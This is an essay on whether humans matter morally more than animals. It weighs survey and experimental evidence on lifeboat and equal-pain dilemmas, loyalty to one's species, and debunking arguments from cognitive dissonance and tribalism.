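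In a telephone survey of about 1,000 Americans, Oklahoma State University researchers led by the economist Bailey Norwood asked about suffering instead of death. The American Farm Bureau Federation sponsored the survey, according to the agricultural news site AgWired. According to Reason's *You=11,500 Sheep* (2007), respondents considered the claim that if a new technology could eliminate either the suffering of one human or the suffering of a certain number of farm animals, "it should be used to eliminate the suffering of the 1 human". Each respondent was given one number of animals, chosen at random from 1, 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000.

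When the choice was between one human and one animal, 86 percent chose the human. That share fell as the number of animals grew. *Consumer Preferences For Farm Animal Welfare*, a summary by Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, reports the conclusion that people would let up to 11,500 farm animals suffer to end the suffering of one human.

If everyone's suffering were equally bad, this rate would correspond to a status weight of 1/11,500, which is far lower than Kagan or McMahan would accept.

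There are good reasons not to take the number seriously. It is larger than any number of animals the survey asked about, so the researchers must have extrapolated beyond the answers they had. Each respondent considered only one number, so the survey doesn't show when any particular person would switch. And 62 percent of respondents thought that farm animal welfare should receive attention despite human suffering, which is hard to reconcile with such an extreme rate.

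The question also left the suffering vague. A respondent might have pictured a child with cancer and a hen in a crowded cage. The human would then be suffering more, so even a unitarian could choose the human. Faunalytics reports that 81 percent of respondents thought that animals and humans have the same ability to feel pain. In Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020*, 91.7 percent of 1,113 American adults agreed that animals feel pain in roughly the same way as humans. But someone who believes that a hen can feel as much pain as a child could still have pictured the child in more pain.

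### Equal capacity for pain and equal pain

The chimpanzee and magical snow experiments do better on this point, because participants are told that everyone in the scenario can feel pain equally. But participants then choose whose life to save, and two individuals who are equally able to feel pain may still have very different amounts to lose by dying.

Suppose a participant thinks that a human and an equally clever chimpanzee would each enjoy 50 units of welfare a year, but that the human has 40 years left and the chimpanzee has 20. The human would lose 2,000 units by dying and the chimpanzee 1,000, so a unitarian would save the human. Some of the 78 percent who saved the human in *Humans first* may have reasoned this way. *Becoming Speciesist* lists lifespan and wellbeing among the factors its experiments did not control for. Researchers could tell participants that both individuals have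 the same number of equally good years left. A preference for the human would then be harder to explain by what each has to lose.

To test the equal-pain case itself, researchers could keep the magical snow and replace the sinking boats with jellyfish. A smart person and an equally smart monkey are each about to feel the same burning pain for one minute. Neither expects it, both will forget it at once, and there is enough ointment for only one. Participants could choose to treat the person, treat the monkey, toss a coin or say they can't decide. The researchers should also ask how bad participants imagined each pain to be, since some will not have pictured equal pains.

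If most people treated the person, this would be evidence that they care about more than how much each has to lose. It would not be evidence for a hierarchy based on mental capacities, since the person and the animal have equal minds. A better test of that hierarchy would use two monkeys, one smarter than the other, who are about to feel the same pain. A unitarian would toss a coin, and so would someone who cared about species but not about minds. People who give more weight to the interests of smarter individuals would treat the smarter monkey.

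People who saved the smarter chimpanzee from the fatal disease only because it had more to lose should have no preference about which monkey to spare when the stings are equal. If people do choose to spare the smarter monkey, the experimenters could estimate the other monkey's status weight by making its sting last longer and seeing when people change their minds.

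## Could the preference be permissible loyalty to our own species?

People who save a person and let an equally clever monkey drown may be favoring their own species the way parents favor their own children. A mother who can reach only one of two drowning children saves her own. She doesn't think the other child matters less, and she would understand if that child's father saved his own child instead of hers.

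The mother believes she may save her own child first, but not that her child's survival is better from every standpoint. People who save the human might likewise believe only that they may save their own kind first. A unitarian can agree, because this permission doesn't imply that a human matters more than a monkey from an impartial standpoint. The hierarchical view requires the stronger claim that saving the human is better, whoever is judging.

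Loyalty to our species and a higher human moral status would lead a human rescuer to the same choice. Suppose that a human and an ordinary mouse each face 10 units of pain, and the rescuer has one dose of painkiller. Loyalty might triple the weight she gives to her own species, or the mouse's pain might count one third as much because mice have a lower moral status. The table compares the human rescuer with two others, a Martian and a mouse that has acquired a human mind.

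| Who has the painkiller | If loyalty triples the weight of one's own species | If mice have a status weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 against 10: treats the human | 10 against 3.3: treats the human |
| Martian | 10 against 10: flips a coin | 10 against 3.3: treats the human |
| Mouse with a human mind | 10 against 30: treats the mouse | 10 against 3.3: treats the human |

### Williams on the human prejudice

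The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans in his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks nothing has absolute importance, because there is no cosmic point of view from which it could. Humans are simply more important "to us", which he finds unsurprising. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking about their mental capacities.

Critics reply that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams thinks people use the two reasons differently. When racists had to justify themselves, few relied on race alone. They claimed, falsely, that Black people were less intelligent or morally weaker. People who favor humans don't usually support their preference with further claims of this kind. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove they are free of prejudice.

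He also asks why rationality or self-awareness should be a better reason than being human. If it is because we value these capacities, we value being human too. Saying that the world is simply better for containing rational beings relies again on the idea of absolute importance.

Williams then imagines benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans would resist and call on others to defend humanity. Williams thinks we would recognize this as an appeal to loyalty, like a threatened ethnic group's appeal to its members. He believes we already act on the same loyalty when we favor humans over animals, but don't need to say so because no other species on Earth can make a rival appeal.

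Williams defends the preference for humans by denying that it rests on any impartial ranking, so his defense doesn't help hierarchy theorists. If he is right, Kagan's judgment that it is better to relieve the human's toothache can only reflect how much humans matter to humans.

Kagan could answer as the bioethicist Julian Savulescu does. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), a defense of Williams, reports Savulescu's argument that someone can think suffering is bad in itself without believing in a cosmic order. Most people who discuss the equal-pain case seem to assume this. They disagree only about whether the same suffering matters more in a human.

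Williams has another argument against impartiality. Utilitarians sometimes appeal to an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally, and Williams thinks anyone who really did this would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would take in happiness too, though Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation. But a rescuer with one dose of painkiller only has to ask what she would do if she belonged to neither the human's species nor the mouse's, which doesn't require taking in all the world's suffering.

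### Is species more like family or more like race?

Some loyalties are better than others. Thomas Hurka observes in *The justification of national partiality* that common sense approves of favoring one's spouse and children, but people widely condemn favoring one's race. Strong intuitions don't reliably separate good loyalties from bad ones. Singer (2004) points out in *Outsiders* that it is easy to find thinkers from different times and places who thought it obvious that we have special obligations to our own race or religion.

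Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, objects that Williams never shows that loyalty to our species is a good kind of loyalty. Even if we have the concept of such loyalty, it doesn't follow that we ought to act on it.

Savulescu thinks species is an arbitrary category. He imagines discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still regard the silicon people as human, because our everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on biology textbooks. This is a good reply to Savulescu, but it doesn't show that species is a better basis for loyalty than race, because people's everyday ideas about race don't depend on biology textbooks either.

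Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider the idea that we can be partial to humanity in the way common sense allows us to be partial to ourselves and our families. The comparison with families is weak if a shared life is what justifies family loyalty. Parents and children look after each other, make plans together and depend on each other. A rescuer shares none of this with a drowning stranger, but may share much of it with her dog. Caviola and colleagues cite an experiment in which a significant number of people would save their own pet over a foreign tourist.

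Biological kinship alone might justify some loyalty to our own species. A man who learns that he has a grown daughter he has never met may feel that he owes her something. McMahan allows that if this bare biological tie matters, membership of the same species might matter too. But he thinks it could matter only minimally, and no more than membership of the same race, which is a similar kind of tie. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) also rejects several arguments that all humans share a nature or a form of life that entitles them to better treatment than animals with equal capacities and potential.

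Hopster's suggestion is more promising. He thinks giving humans special protection might be justified if our species faced extinction, because humans have built up knowledge, culture and institutions together over many generations. However, the death of one drowning stranger doesn't threaten human culture. And if human culture is worth protecting, a Martian has a reason to protect it too, so the reason isn't loyalty to our own species.

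We can also judge loyalties by their effects. Children generally do better when their own parents look after them, so even someone who cares equally about all children can approve of parents who put their own first. McMahan weighs the effects of loyalty to our species in *The Ethics of Killing*. This loyalty benefits the relatively few people with severe cognitive impairments. But vast numbers of animals are farmed, killed for fur or used to test cosmetics by people who are indifferent to them and stand to gain. McMahan concludes that the harm greatly outweighs the good.

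This is a strong objection to a loyalty that lets people disregard animals, but not to one that only breaks ties in emergencies. Someone could give animals' interests full weight, refuse to eat meat, and still save a human over a dog when both have the same amount to lose. The arguments from kinship and shared culture might justify that much.

### Would an outsider save the human?

People may be acting on loyalty to our species, whether or not it is justified. If they are, they should expect an outsider to have no preference for humans. Caviola and colleagues tested this by giving 214 Americans dilemmas involving the Atlans and a second invented extraterrestrial species, the Bredlans, with everyone described as having an equally advanced mind. Some participants said what a human rescuer should do, and the others what an Atlan rescuer should do.

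| Rescuer | Choice | Save the former | Flip a coin | Save the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Human | Human or Bredlan | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Human | Atlan or Bredlan | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan | Atlan or human | 40.1% | 46.3% | 13.6% |
| Atlan | Atlan or Bredlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

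When the rescuer was an Atlan, an outsider to both species, 72 percent of participants thought it should flip a coin to choose between a human and a Bredlan. The share who favored saving the human was only 8 percentage points higher than the share who favored saving the Bredlan, compared with 47 points when the rescuer was human.

This counts against a ranking based on species but not against Kagan's. Because humans and Bredlans have equal minds, Kagan would also tell the Atlan to flip a coin. To test his view, the researchers would have needed to ask about an Atlan choosing between a human and a mouse in equal pain, which they didn't do. Most people would presumably want the Atlan to save a drowning human before a drowning mouse, but unitarians would agree because the human has more to lose.

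### Would a chimpanzee be right to save a chimpanzee?

If we may put our own species first, members of other species should be allowed to do the same. Caviola and colleagues call this view species-relativism. They contrast it with pro-human species-absolutism, the view that everyone, including members of other species, should put humans first.

To separate the two, they told 394 people about an accident that had trapped chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans inside a research facility. The humans and chimpanzees had comparable abilities, including a basic sense of right and wrong. Only one individual could get food to them, and that individual had to choose which group to feed. For some participants this individual was a human, and for others a chimpanzee.

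When participants had to pick one group, 79 percent said that the human should feed the humans, and 60 percent said that the chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees, so a majority accepted loyalty in each case. But loyalty alone would not explain why 40 percent thought the chimpanzee should put humans first, while only 21 percent thought the human should put chimpanzees first.

Participants also answered on a scale from 1 (much more right to feed one's own species) to 7 (much more right to feed the other), with 4 meaning equally right. The average was 2.90 when the rescuer was human. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, it was 3.85, which was not significantly different from 4. Some participants may have doubted that a chimpanzee can have obligations to other chimpanzees, which would make their answers less informative about human superiority.

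The study with Atlans and Bredlans avoids that problem, and we can use it to estimate how much of the preference for humans is loyalty. Let L be the lead, in percentage points, that participants give to the rescuer's own species, and A the lead they give to humans whoever the rescuer is. When a human chooses between a human and an Atlan, L and A both count toward the human, who leads by 55.8 − 1.0 = 54.8 points. When an Atlan makes the same choice, L counts toward the Atlan and A toward the human, and the Atlan leads by 40.1 − 13.6 = 26.5 points.

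L + A = 54.8

L − A = 26.5

So L is about 41 points and A about 14. The choices involving Bredlans give similar figures. Atlans' preference for an Atlan over a Bredlan, which can reflect only loyalty, is 39 points, and their preference for a human over a Bredlan, which can't reflect loyalty, is 8 points.

On these figures, loyalty accounts for roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the preference for humans over extraterrestrials with equal minds. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the two influences simply add up, and because only a little over a hundred people answered about each rescuer. Caviola and colleagues also conclude that both influences are real, and that only a minority of participants treated humans as superior in an absolute sense. They expected religious people to do so more often, but found no significant association.

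### Would it be wrong to help the animal?

Suppose the rescuer gives her one dose of painkiller to the mouse, although the human's pain is equally bad. If relieving the human would have been better and required no extra sacrifice from her, it is hard to see how she was free to choose the mouse. So someone who thinks she may help the human, but does nothing wrong by helping the mouse, probably doesn't accept the hierarchical view. That judgment fits better with a permission to favor one's own species.

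The judgment that the rescuer must help the human is harder to interpret, because loyalty can create duties as well as permissions. A mother who flipped a coin between her own child and a stranger's would be failing her child. We therefore also have to ask whether a Martian rescuer must help the human, since only a duty that binds the Martian too would support hierarchy.

In ordinary rescues, people seem to think that saving the human is required. Caviola and colleagues expect most of us to be baffled by someone who carries a cat out of a burning building and leaves a person behind. But the person has more to lose than the cat, so a unitarian would also condemn this rescuer.

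The experiments can't settle whether people consider the preference required when the stakes are equal, because participants could not answer that a rescuer may favor her own species but doesn't have to. Still, 43 percent thought a human should flip a coin between a human and an Atlan, so they can't have thought saving the human was required. Researchers could learn more by describing a human who saved the Atlan and asking whether she acted wrongly.

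### What if neither of them is human?

Suppose a dog and a mouse are in equal pain, and we have only enough painkiller for one. Loyalty to humans gives us no reason to prefer either. A hierarchy theorist who thinks dogs have richer minds will treat the dog, and a unitarian will flip a coin.

Many people would probably treat the dog, but people are fond of dogs and live with them, so a pig and a rat would make a fairer test. If people still treated the pig, that would be better evidence for a hierarchy than any choice between a human and a mouse. People's preference for the cleverer of two chimpanzees doesn't settle the matter, because they were choosing whose life to save.

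But people's preferences among nonhumans don't depend only on mental capacities. Caviola and colleagues asked 249 people about either monkeys or Atlans, describing the two species' mental capacities identically. Among those who chose whom to help, 63.3 percent favored a human over an Atlan and 81.8 percent favored a human over a monkey. Others said whether they should actively harm a nonhuman if this were the only way to help a human. The share who said yes was 35.1 percent for an Atlan and 57 percent for a monkey.

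Neither the Atlan nor the monkey is human, so loyalty to humans should count equally against both. Participants also thought that typical Atlans and typical monkeys were about equally intelligent and about equally similar to humans. But when they rated how much each is an animal on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave monkeys an average of 6.50 and Atlans 4.28.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people value animals less just because they are animals. They call this evidence exploratory because people may instead feel a special obligation to visitors from space. A direct choice between a monkey and an Atlan (one of these visitors) would help rule out loyalty to humans as an explanation, but the study didn't include one.

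### How much of the lifeboat can loyalty explain?

Unequal stakes are enough to explain why we should save one human over one dog. Loyalty could explain some of the choices that unequal stakes don't, such as saving the woman with a severe cognitive impairment over a dog with just as much to lose.

Loyalty to our species could also help explain why most American adults would save one human over a hundred dogs. On the earlier figures, the human's death is a loss of 2,000 units and each dog's is a loss of 80, so a rescuer who adds up losses would have to give the human more than four times the usual weight to choose the human. A mother might reasonably do this for her child, but it is much harder to justify for a stranger whose only connection with the rescuer is that both are human.

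Loyalty is an even worse justification for harming animals. A mother may save her own child before someone else's, but she may not kill someone else's child to get a kidney for her own. If loyalty to our species has the same limit, we may not harm a monkey to help a human, though over half of the participants who were asked about monkeys were willing to do so. Anyone who thinks that such harm is permissible needs another reason, such as the view that monkeys have weaker rights than humans.

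Loyalty also can't justify Kagan's judgment about equal stakes, because he thinks that helping the human is *better*, not just that humans may prefer it. A mother whose child was in a plane crash can hope that her child is the one survivor. She doesn't have to think it would be impartially worse if another child survived instead. Similarly, we can hope that the human gets the painkiller without thinking that this is the better outcome.

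But loyalty might still cause people to make Kagan's judgment. Patriots often believe that their country is the best, when they only have reason to believe that it is theirs. People who think that a human's pain matters more than a mouse's could be making the same mistake. Imagining a Martian with the painkiller may not correct it, since the person imagining the Martian is human and may give it her own loyalties. She is less likely to make this mistake when comparing a pig with a rat.

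## Are the intuitions products of bias?

Someone who believes that her country is the best in the world would probably believe the same of another country if she had grown up there. Once she realizes this, she has a reason to doubt her belief, even if nobody has shown her a better country. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, gives its usual form:

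1. A certain process explains why we believe something.
2. The process is off-track, meaning that it doesn't lead people toward the truth on that subject.
3. So our belief is unjustified.

He illustrates it with an imaginary pill that makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. A woman who learns that the pill caused her belief should suspend judgment until she finds other evidence. She shouldn't conclude that Napoleon won.

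Some philosophers have used this form of argument against the belief that incest is wrong even when it harms nobody. Children of close relatives have more birth defects, so natural selection would have favored ancestors who were repelled by incest, whether or not harmless incest is wrong.

Debunking arguments are useful when two people have conflicting intuitions and neither can persuade the other. Kagan says Singer can't dismiss as a mere intuition the belief that human suffering counts for more than animal suffering, because Singer also relies on intuition when he says that sentience matters morally. Hopster replies that we needn't trust the two intuitions equally. He thinks we should be especially suspicious of intuitions that benefit the people who have them, as the belief that humans matter more does.

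### Eating animals and caring about them

Jaquet thinks people believe animals matter less than humans largely because people eat animals. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs. A smoker who knows that smoking is dangerous can relieve this discomfort by quitting or by persuading himself that the evidence is weak.

Most meat-eaters are in a similar position. At some level, they believe that eating meat harms animals, that people don't need to eat so much of it, and that it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily. Psychologists call this conflict the meat paradox. Some people resolve it by becoming vegetarians, but most change their beliefs instead. They may decide that meat is necessary for their health, that animals don't feel much, or that animals matter less than humans.

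*Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism* (Jaquet 2023) describes two experiments that support this account. Brock Bastian and colleagues showed people a picture of a lamb or a cow and told them either that the animal would spend its time eating grass or that it would be killed for meat. Those who were told it would be killed thought it had lesser mental abilities. Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave people either dried beef or nuts to eat, and those who ate the beef then assigned animals a lower moral status.

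Jaquet and Florian Cova ran three online studies to find out whether dissonance also makes people more speciesist. Participants first reported how often they ate meat, to bring their own behavior to mind, and then read a short text. In the first study, they read about someone who was a vegetarian for either ethical or health reasons. In the second, they read about either how livestock live or how farmers grow grain. In the third, they read either an argument that eating meat is wrong because it makes animals suffer unnecessarily or a text about the health benefits of a vegetarian diet.

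Everyone then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One was "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals."

In all three studies in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* (Hill and Bertrand, 2020), meat-eaters who had read about ethical reasons to avoid meat gave more speciesist answers than the other meat-eaters. The effect was small but striking, since a reminder of what animals suffer made people rank animals lower. The averages were 3.8 to 4.2 for those who had read about ethical reasons and 3.6 to 3.8 for the others.

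Among the 1,510 meat-eaters in the three studies, those who ate meat more often tended to give more speciesist answers (a correlation of .17). But the frequency of eating meat accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in speciesism scores. It accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in how strongly people believed that meat is necessary (a correlation of .43), so meat-eaters may justify their diet more often by claiming that meat is necessary than by ranking humans above animals. The 81 vegetarian participants answered the speciesist statements with "rather disagree" on average.

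### Did dissonance create the belief?

Hill and Bertrand accept that dissonance strengthens the belief that humans matter more, but they doubt that it is the main cause. They imagine a similar survey in the United States before the Civil War. Slave owners give racist statements an average rating of 4, or 5 if they have just read moral arguments against slavery. People who don't own slaves give an average of 2. We would conclude that owning slaves makes people more racist. But non-owners who only *rather* disagree that white people's interests should always come first are still racist, and something other than owning slaves must have made them so.

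Hill and Bertrand think that the vegetarians' answers may hide some speciesism in the same way. Vegetarians who reject the claim that human interests should *always* come first may still think that human interests should sometimes come first, even when an animal has as much at stake.

Attitudes toward dogs are another problem for Jaquet's explanation. If people ranked animals below humans mainly to excuse eating them, we would expect Americans, who rarely eat dogs, to rank dogs about as high as humans. But most of the American adults in the sinking-boat experiment would save one human over even a hundred dogs.

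Jaquet anticipated the objection that his studies show only that dissonance influences the belief. He agrees that no belief has a single cause, but replies that we should have less confidence in a belief if something irrelevant has strengthened it, whatever first produced it. He also makes the bolder claim that dissonance is the main cause. Participants who read about health or grain were meat-eaters too, so they presumably felt some dissonance every day, and the ethical texts only increased it in those who read them. On this account, vegetarians score low because they have much less to excuse.

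But vegetarians may also have given up meat *because* they already thought that animals matter. Jaquet argues that people's behavior shapes their beliefs as well, pointing to cases in which their judgments about an animal depend on how they use it. People who object to bullfights often accept the slaughter of calves for meat. In an experiment by Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan, information about tapirs' intelligence affected how much moral standing participants gave them. Similar information about pigs had no effect, although the participants agreed that intelligence matters in general.

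A defender of hierarchy might suggest that dissonance leads people to the truth indirectly. For example, a man who feels uneasy about eating pork could think hard and discover a good reason to believe that pigs matter less. Jaquet thinks this is unlikely, because the same unease leads people to conclude that animals feel no pain and that nobody can be healthy without meat. They don't reach those conclusions by reasoning well, so they probably don't reach the conclusion about moral status that way either. He admits that further experiments could prove him wrong.

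Jaquet's modest claim seems right. The experiments show that people's desire to excuse their own behavior affects how much they think animals matter. They don't show that most people would regard animals as equals without this desire. Hill and Bertrand point out that nearly all our beliefs owe something to irrelevant influences. If people would still put humans first without eating meat, Jaquet has to show that whatever else leads them to do so doesn't track the truth either.

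### Insiders and outsiders

Jaquet has proposed a second cause, which he calls tribalism. For most of the last 50,000 to 100,000 years, humans lived in societies of a few thousand people, too many for everyone to know everyone else. They evolved a tendency to look for signs that a stranger belonged to their own tribe and to treat outsiders worse. Tribes have mostly disappeared, but people now favor their own nation, race or religion in the same way. They even favor groups that experimenters have assigned them to at random. Jaquet thinks we treat animals as outsiders too, because the difference between humans and animals is one of the most noticeable of all.

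The choices involving Atlans and Bredlans fit this explanation, since loyalty accounted for most of the preference for humans over equally intelligent extraterrestrials. However, many participants thought that an Atlan should put Atlans first. They favored their own group without believing that humans matter more from every standpoint. Tribalism therefore explains the preference for humans better than it explains the belief that humans have a higher moral status. Jaquet also says that even young children are tribalistic, though they favor humans over animals less than adults do.

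Jaquet gives two reasons to think that tribalism is off-track. The first is that natural selection favored it because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the resulting moral beliefs were true. But natural selection also shaped our aversion to pain and our sympathy for those who suffer. If this origin were enough to discredit a moral belief, we would also have to doubt that suffering is bad, which unitarians assume when they count human and animal suffering equally. His second reason is stronger. Tribalism has produced many beliefs that we know to be false, especially about race, so we shouldn't trust it about species without further evidence.

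Jaquet uses these two causes to answer philosophers who defend the special status of humans by appealing to common sense. They follow G. E. Moore's response to skeptics. Suppose a skeptic argues that you can't know you have hands, because you can't rule out that you're in a computer simulation. Even if you can't find the mistake in the argument, you are surer that you know you have hands than of the skeptic's premises, so you can reasonably reject one of them.

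Critics of speciesism argue that humans can matter more than animals only if some morally relevant difference separates all humans from all animals, and that there is no such difference. Curtis and Vehmas reply that we are less sure of these premises than we are that humans matter more.

Some philosophers think all such replies are dogmatic or assume what they are supposed to prove. Jaquet is more sympathetic, since the reply depends on comparing how plausible each side's premises are. But he thinks our confidence can support the reply only if we acquired it properly. If you learned that a pill had made you certain that you know you have hands, you could no longer use this certainty against the skeptic. He thinks people who are certain that humans matter more are in the same position, because dissonance and tribalism have inflated their confidence.

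### Speciesism and other prejudices

People who rank animals low also tend to rank some groups of humans low. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) tested 27 statements about animals on 1,108 Americans and kept six as a measure of speciesism. In a later study, people who scored higher on this measure tended to be more racist, sexist and homophobic. They also tended to be more supportive of inequality between social groups, which psychologists call social dominance orientation.

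Hopster thinks these correlations strengthen the case against speciesism. They do suggest that some people believe in human superiority because they like hierarchies or dislike outsiders in general. But prejudiced people can hold true beliefs, and we can't infer from a correlation why any particular person believes that humans matter more.

One of the six statements is that humans have the right to use animals however they want to, and others endorse keeping animals in circuses and trading them like possessions. Kagan, who thinks our present treatment of animals is monstrous, would presumably reject most of them. He might agree that animals always count for less than humans, but someone who agreed with only that statement would get a low score overall. So the correlations are much better evidence about people who think we may do almost anything to animals than about people who think an animal's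 pain matters a great deal, but somewhat less than a human's.

### How people judge animals' minds

People may also save the human because they underestimate what animals can think and feel. This is hard to test directly because scientists don't know exactly how much a pig thinks and feels. Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in *Changing minds about minds* by testing how people respond to evidence.

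Participants rated how certain they were, from 0 to 100, that pigs have each of 16 mental capacities, such as empathy and planning. After each answer, they received a hint that pigs do or do not have the capacity. They knew that two out of three hints were accurate. Later, they answered the same questions again.

Probability theory tells us how much such a hint should change someone's mind. Suppose a woman is 60 percent certain that pigs feel empathy, and the hint says that they do. Her confidence should rise to 75 percent:

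(0.6 × 2/3) ÷ (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75

If the hint says that pigs don't feel empathy, her confidence should fall to about 43 percent. On average, participants raised their confidence too little when a hint favored pigs' minds and lowered it too much when it didn't. In another experiment, participants rated the favorable hints as more accurate than the unfavorable ones but still gave the favorable hints too little weight. The bias was weaker when the questions were about humans.

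These results are a problem for Jaquet, because 400 vegetarians and vegans showed the bias about as strongly as 401 meat-eaters. A desire to keep eating pigs can't explain why people who don't eat them are also too skeptical about pigs' minds. Perhaps the bias comes from tribalism, or from a more general wish to believe that humans are special.

The bias could affect our judgments about lifeboats and toothaches, but only by distorting our estimate of what the animal has at stake. If we underestimate how much a dog enjoys its life, we will also underestimate what it loses by drowning. If we are reluctant to believe that a mouse feels much, we may not really imagine its toothache being as bad as a human's.

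### What happens when people think it over

Hopster suggests that we should trust speciesist intuitions less if they are hasty reactions that people give up after reflection. Caviola and Capraro's experiments in *Liking but Devaluing Animals* suggest that they are not. Some participants were asked to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason. In one study, 660 people used a scale from 1 to 7 to choose between helping a human and a highly intelligent chimpanzee, or between helping a dog and a pig. In another, 508 people said how they would divide $100 between two charities.

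| Choice | Told to rely on emotion | Told to rely on reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee (7 = definitely the human) | 5.97 | 6.42 |
| Dog or pig (7 = definitely the dog) | 6.15 | 5.23 |
| Amount for humans rather than animals | $55.20 | $72.86 |
| Amount for dogs rather than pigs | $74.36 | $63.31 |

Thinking about reasons made people favor humans more and dogs less. Caviola and Capraro explain this by distinguishing how much people like a being from how much moral status they think it has. Participants in the charity study liked animals about as much as humans, but believed humans should matter more morally. They liked dogs much more than pigs, but thought dogs should matter only slightly more.

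This counts against the idea that people prefer humans only out of affection for their own kind. Hierarchy theorists can also point out that people kept the preference when they tried to be reasonable. But trying to be reasonable doesn't protect anyone from bias. A meat-eater who wants to excuse his behavior needs reasons, so telling him to rely on reason may simply encourage him to produce some.

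Caviola and Capraro also acknowledge that their instructions may not have changed how people thought. Some participants may only have given the answers they considered rational or emotional. Nobody in these experiments heard the arguments for and against treating animals as equals, so we can't infer from the results what people would believe after comparing their judgments with rival principles, as Rawls recommended.

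### Are rankings among animals biased too?

A desire to excuse eating meat can't explain every ranking of animals. If someone who eats neither dogs nor mice thinks that a dog's pain matters more than an equal pain in a mouse, her ranking doesn't excuse anything she eats. Someone who eats pork but not rats has a motive to rank pigs below rats. If she would still give a painkiller to a pig rather than to a rat in equal pain, she would be doing so despite that motive.

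The experiment with tapirs even gives hierarchy theorists some support. Jaquet uses it to show that people ignore pigs' intelligence when doing so is convenient. But participants had no such reason to ignore tapirs' intelligence, and it did affect how much moral standing they gave tapirs. If we should trust people's judgments most when they have nothing to gain, this is some evidence that psychological capacities matter to moral status. A unitarian could reply that participants assumed intelligent tapirs suffer more or have more to lose.

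People's rankings of animals can be biased in other ways. Affection seems to explain much of the preference for dogs, since the preference weakened when people were trying to be reasonable. In a further study by Caviola and Capraro, participants on average gave dogs about the same moral status as chimpanzees, elephants and pigs (4.06 on a scale where 4 meant equal).

If people put humans on one level and all these animals on another, their view would be closer to the two-level model than to Kagan's several levels. But the average doesn't establish that they do, because it could also come from people who rank chimpanzees above dogs and dogs above pigs.

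We might also suspect that the standard hierarchy theorists use is biased. Humans excel at reasoning and planning, so it is convenient for us to believe that these abilities determine moral status. An animal then ranks high if its mind resembles ours, so the bias could affect even a comparison between a pig and a rat, where no human's interests are at stake. One way to test for this bias is to ask whether people would accept the same standard if other beings ranked above them.

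Jaquet aims to debunk only the belief that humans matter more because they are human. In his 2023 chapter, he says that someone can reject speciesism and still believe that there is more than one moral status. McMahan, for example, thinks that rational and self-aware individuals have a higher status than others, whatever their species. Kagan thinks that ordinary humans matter more because of their minds, so Jaquet's argument threatens his view only if the same biases also produced the judgments that Kagan relies on.

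### General attitudes and equal pain

None of the experiments shows that bias produced the intuitions, because Jaquet and Cova measured general attitudes, not judgments about equal pain. For example, the statement that human interests should always have priority when they conflict with animals' interests is false on Kagan's view. If a pig has a status weight of 0.1, its loss of 100 units of welfare counts as 10, which is more than a human's loss of 5. Kagan could therefore disagree with the statement as firmly as a vegetarian.

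General statements in questionnaires can also make unitarians look like speciesists. Hopster describes a respondent who believes similar interests count equally but thinks that humans and animals rarely have similar interests. She might often put humans first, so a questionnaire could classify her as a speciesist even though she would flip a coin between a human and a mouse in equal pain.

Dissonance may also fail to explain Kagan's judgment because people adopt a belief to relieve dissonance only if the belief would excuse what they do. Suppose a chicken loses 20 units of welfare so that someone can have a meal that gives him 1 unit more than a vegetarian meal would. If he only compares the gain with the loss, the meal is justified only if the chicken's status weight is below 0.05. Believing that the weight is 0.5 wouldn't excuse the meal, because the chicken's loss would still count as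 10 units. So although the desire to keep eating meat is a good explanation of why people give animals almost no weight, it is a poor explanation of why someone would think that a mouse's pain matters slightly less than a human's.

Researchers could test this by giving meat-eaters one of Jaquet and Cova's texts, then asking whether they would give a single painkiller to a human or a pig in equal pain, or flip a coin. If people who had read about the suffering of farm animals were less willing to flip a coin, dissonance would be affecting the judgment Kagan relies on. Researchers could also ask vegetarians. If most of them gave the painkiller to the human, a desire to excuse eating meat couldn't be the main explanation. If they flipped a coin while meat-eaters didn't, Jaquet's explanation would be more plausible, although some vegetarians might have given up meat because they already counted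 animals' pain equally.

### Could unitarians be biased as well?

Unitarians may be biased too. Hill and Bertrand suggest that vegetarians may exaggerate how much animals matter because they have already put effort into helping animals. Someone who has given up her favorite foods would like to think it was worth it. Dissonance can therefore strengthen the belief that animals matter a great deal as well as the belief that they matter little.

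Vegetarians also remember evidence about animals selectively. *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reports nine experiments, with 3,162 people, on memory for statements about animals' minds. Half of the statements suggested that the animal had a sophisticated mind, and half suggested that it didn't. Shortly after reading them, vegetarians and vegans remembered more of the statements that favored the animals, for both food animals and companion animals. Meat-eaters did the same for companion animals such as dogs, but not for food animals such as pigs. A week later, both meat-eaters and vegetarians had begun to shift toward remembering the statements that didn't favor the animals.

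Emotion may also strengthen unitarians' intuitions. Participants in Caviola and Capraro's experiments treated humans and animals more equally when they relied on their feelings. If we distrust the preference for dogs because it depends on affection, we should ask whether affection for animals also makes unitarianism seem more plausible.

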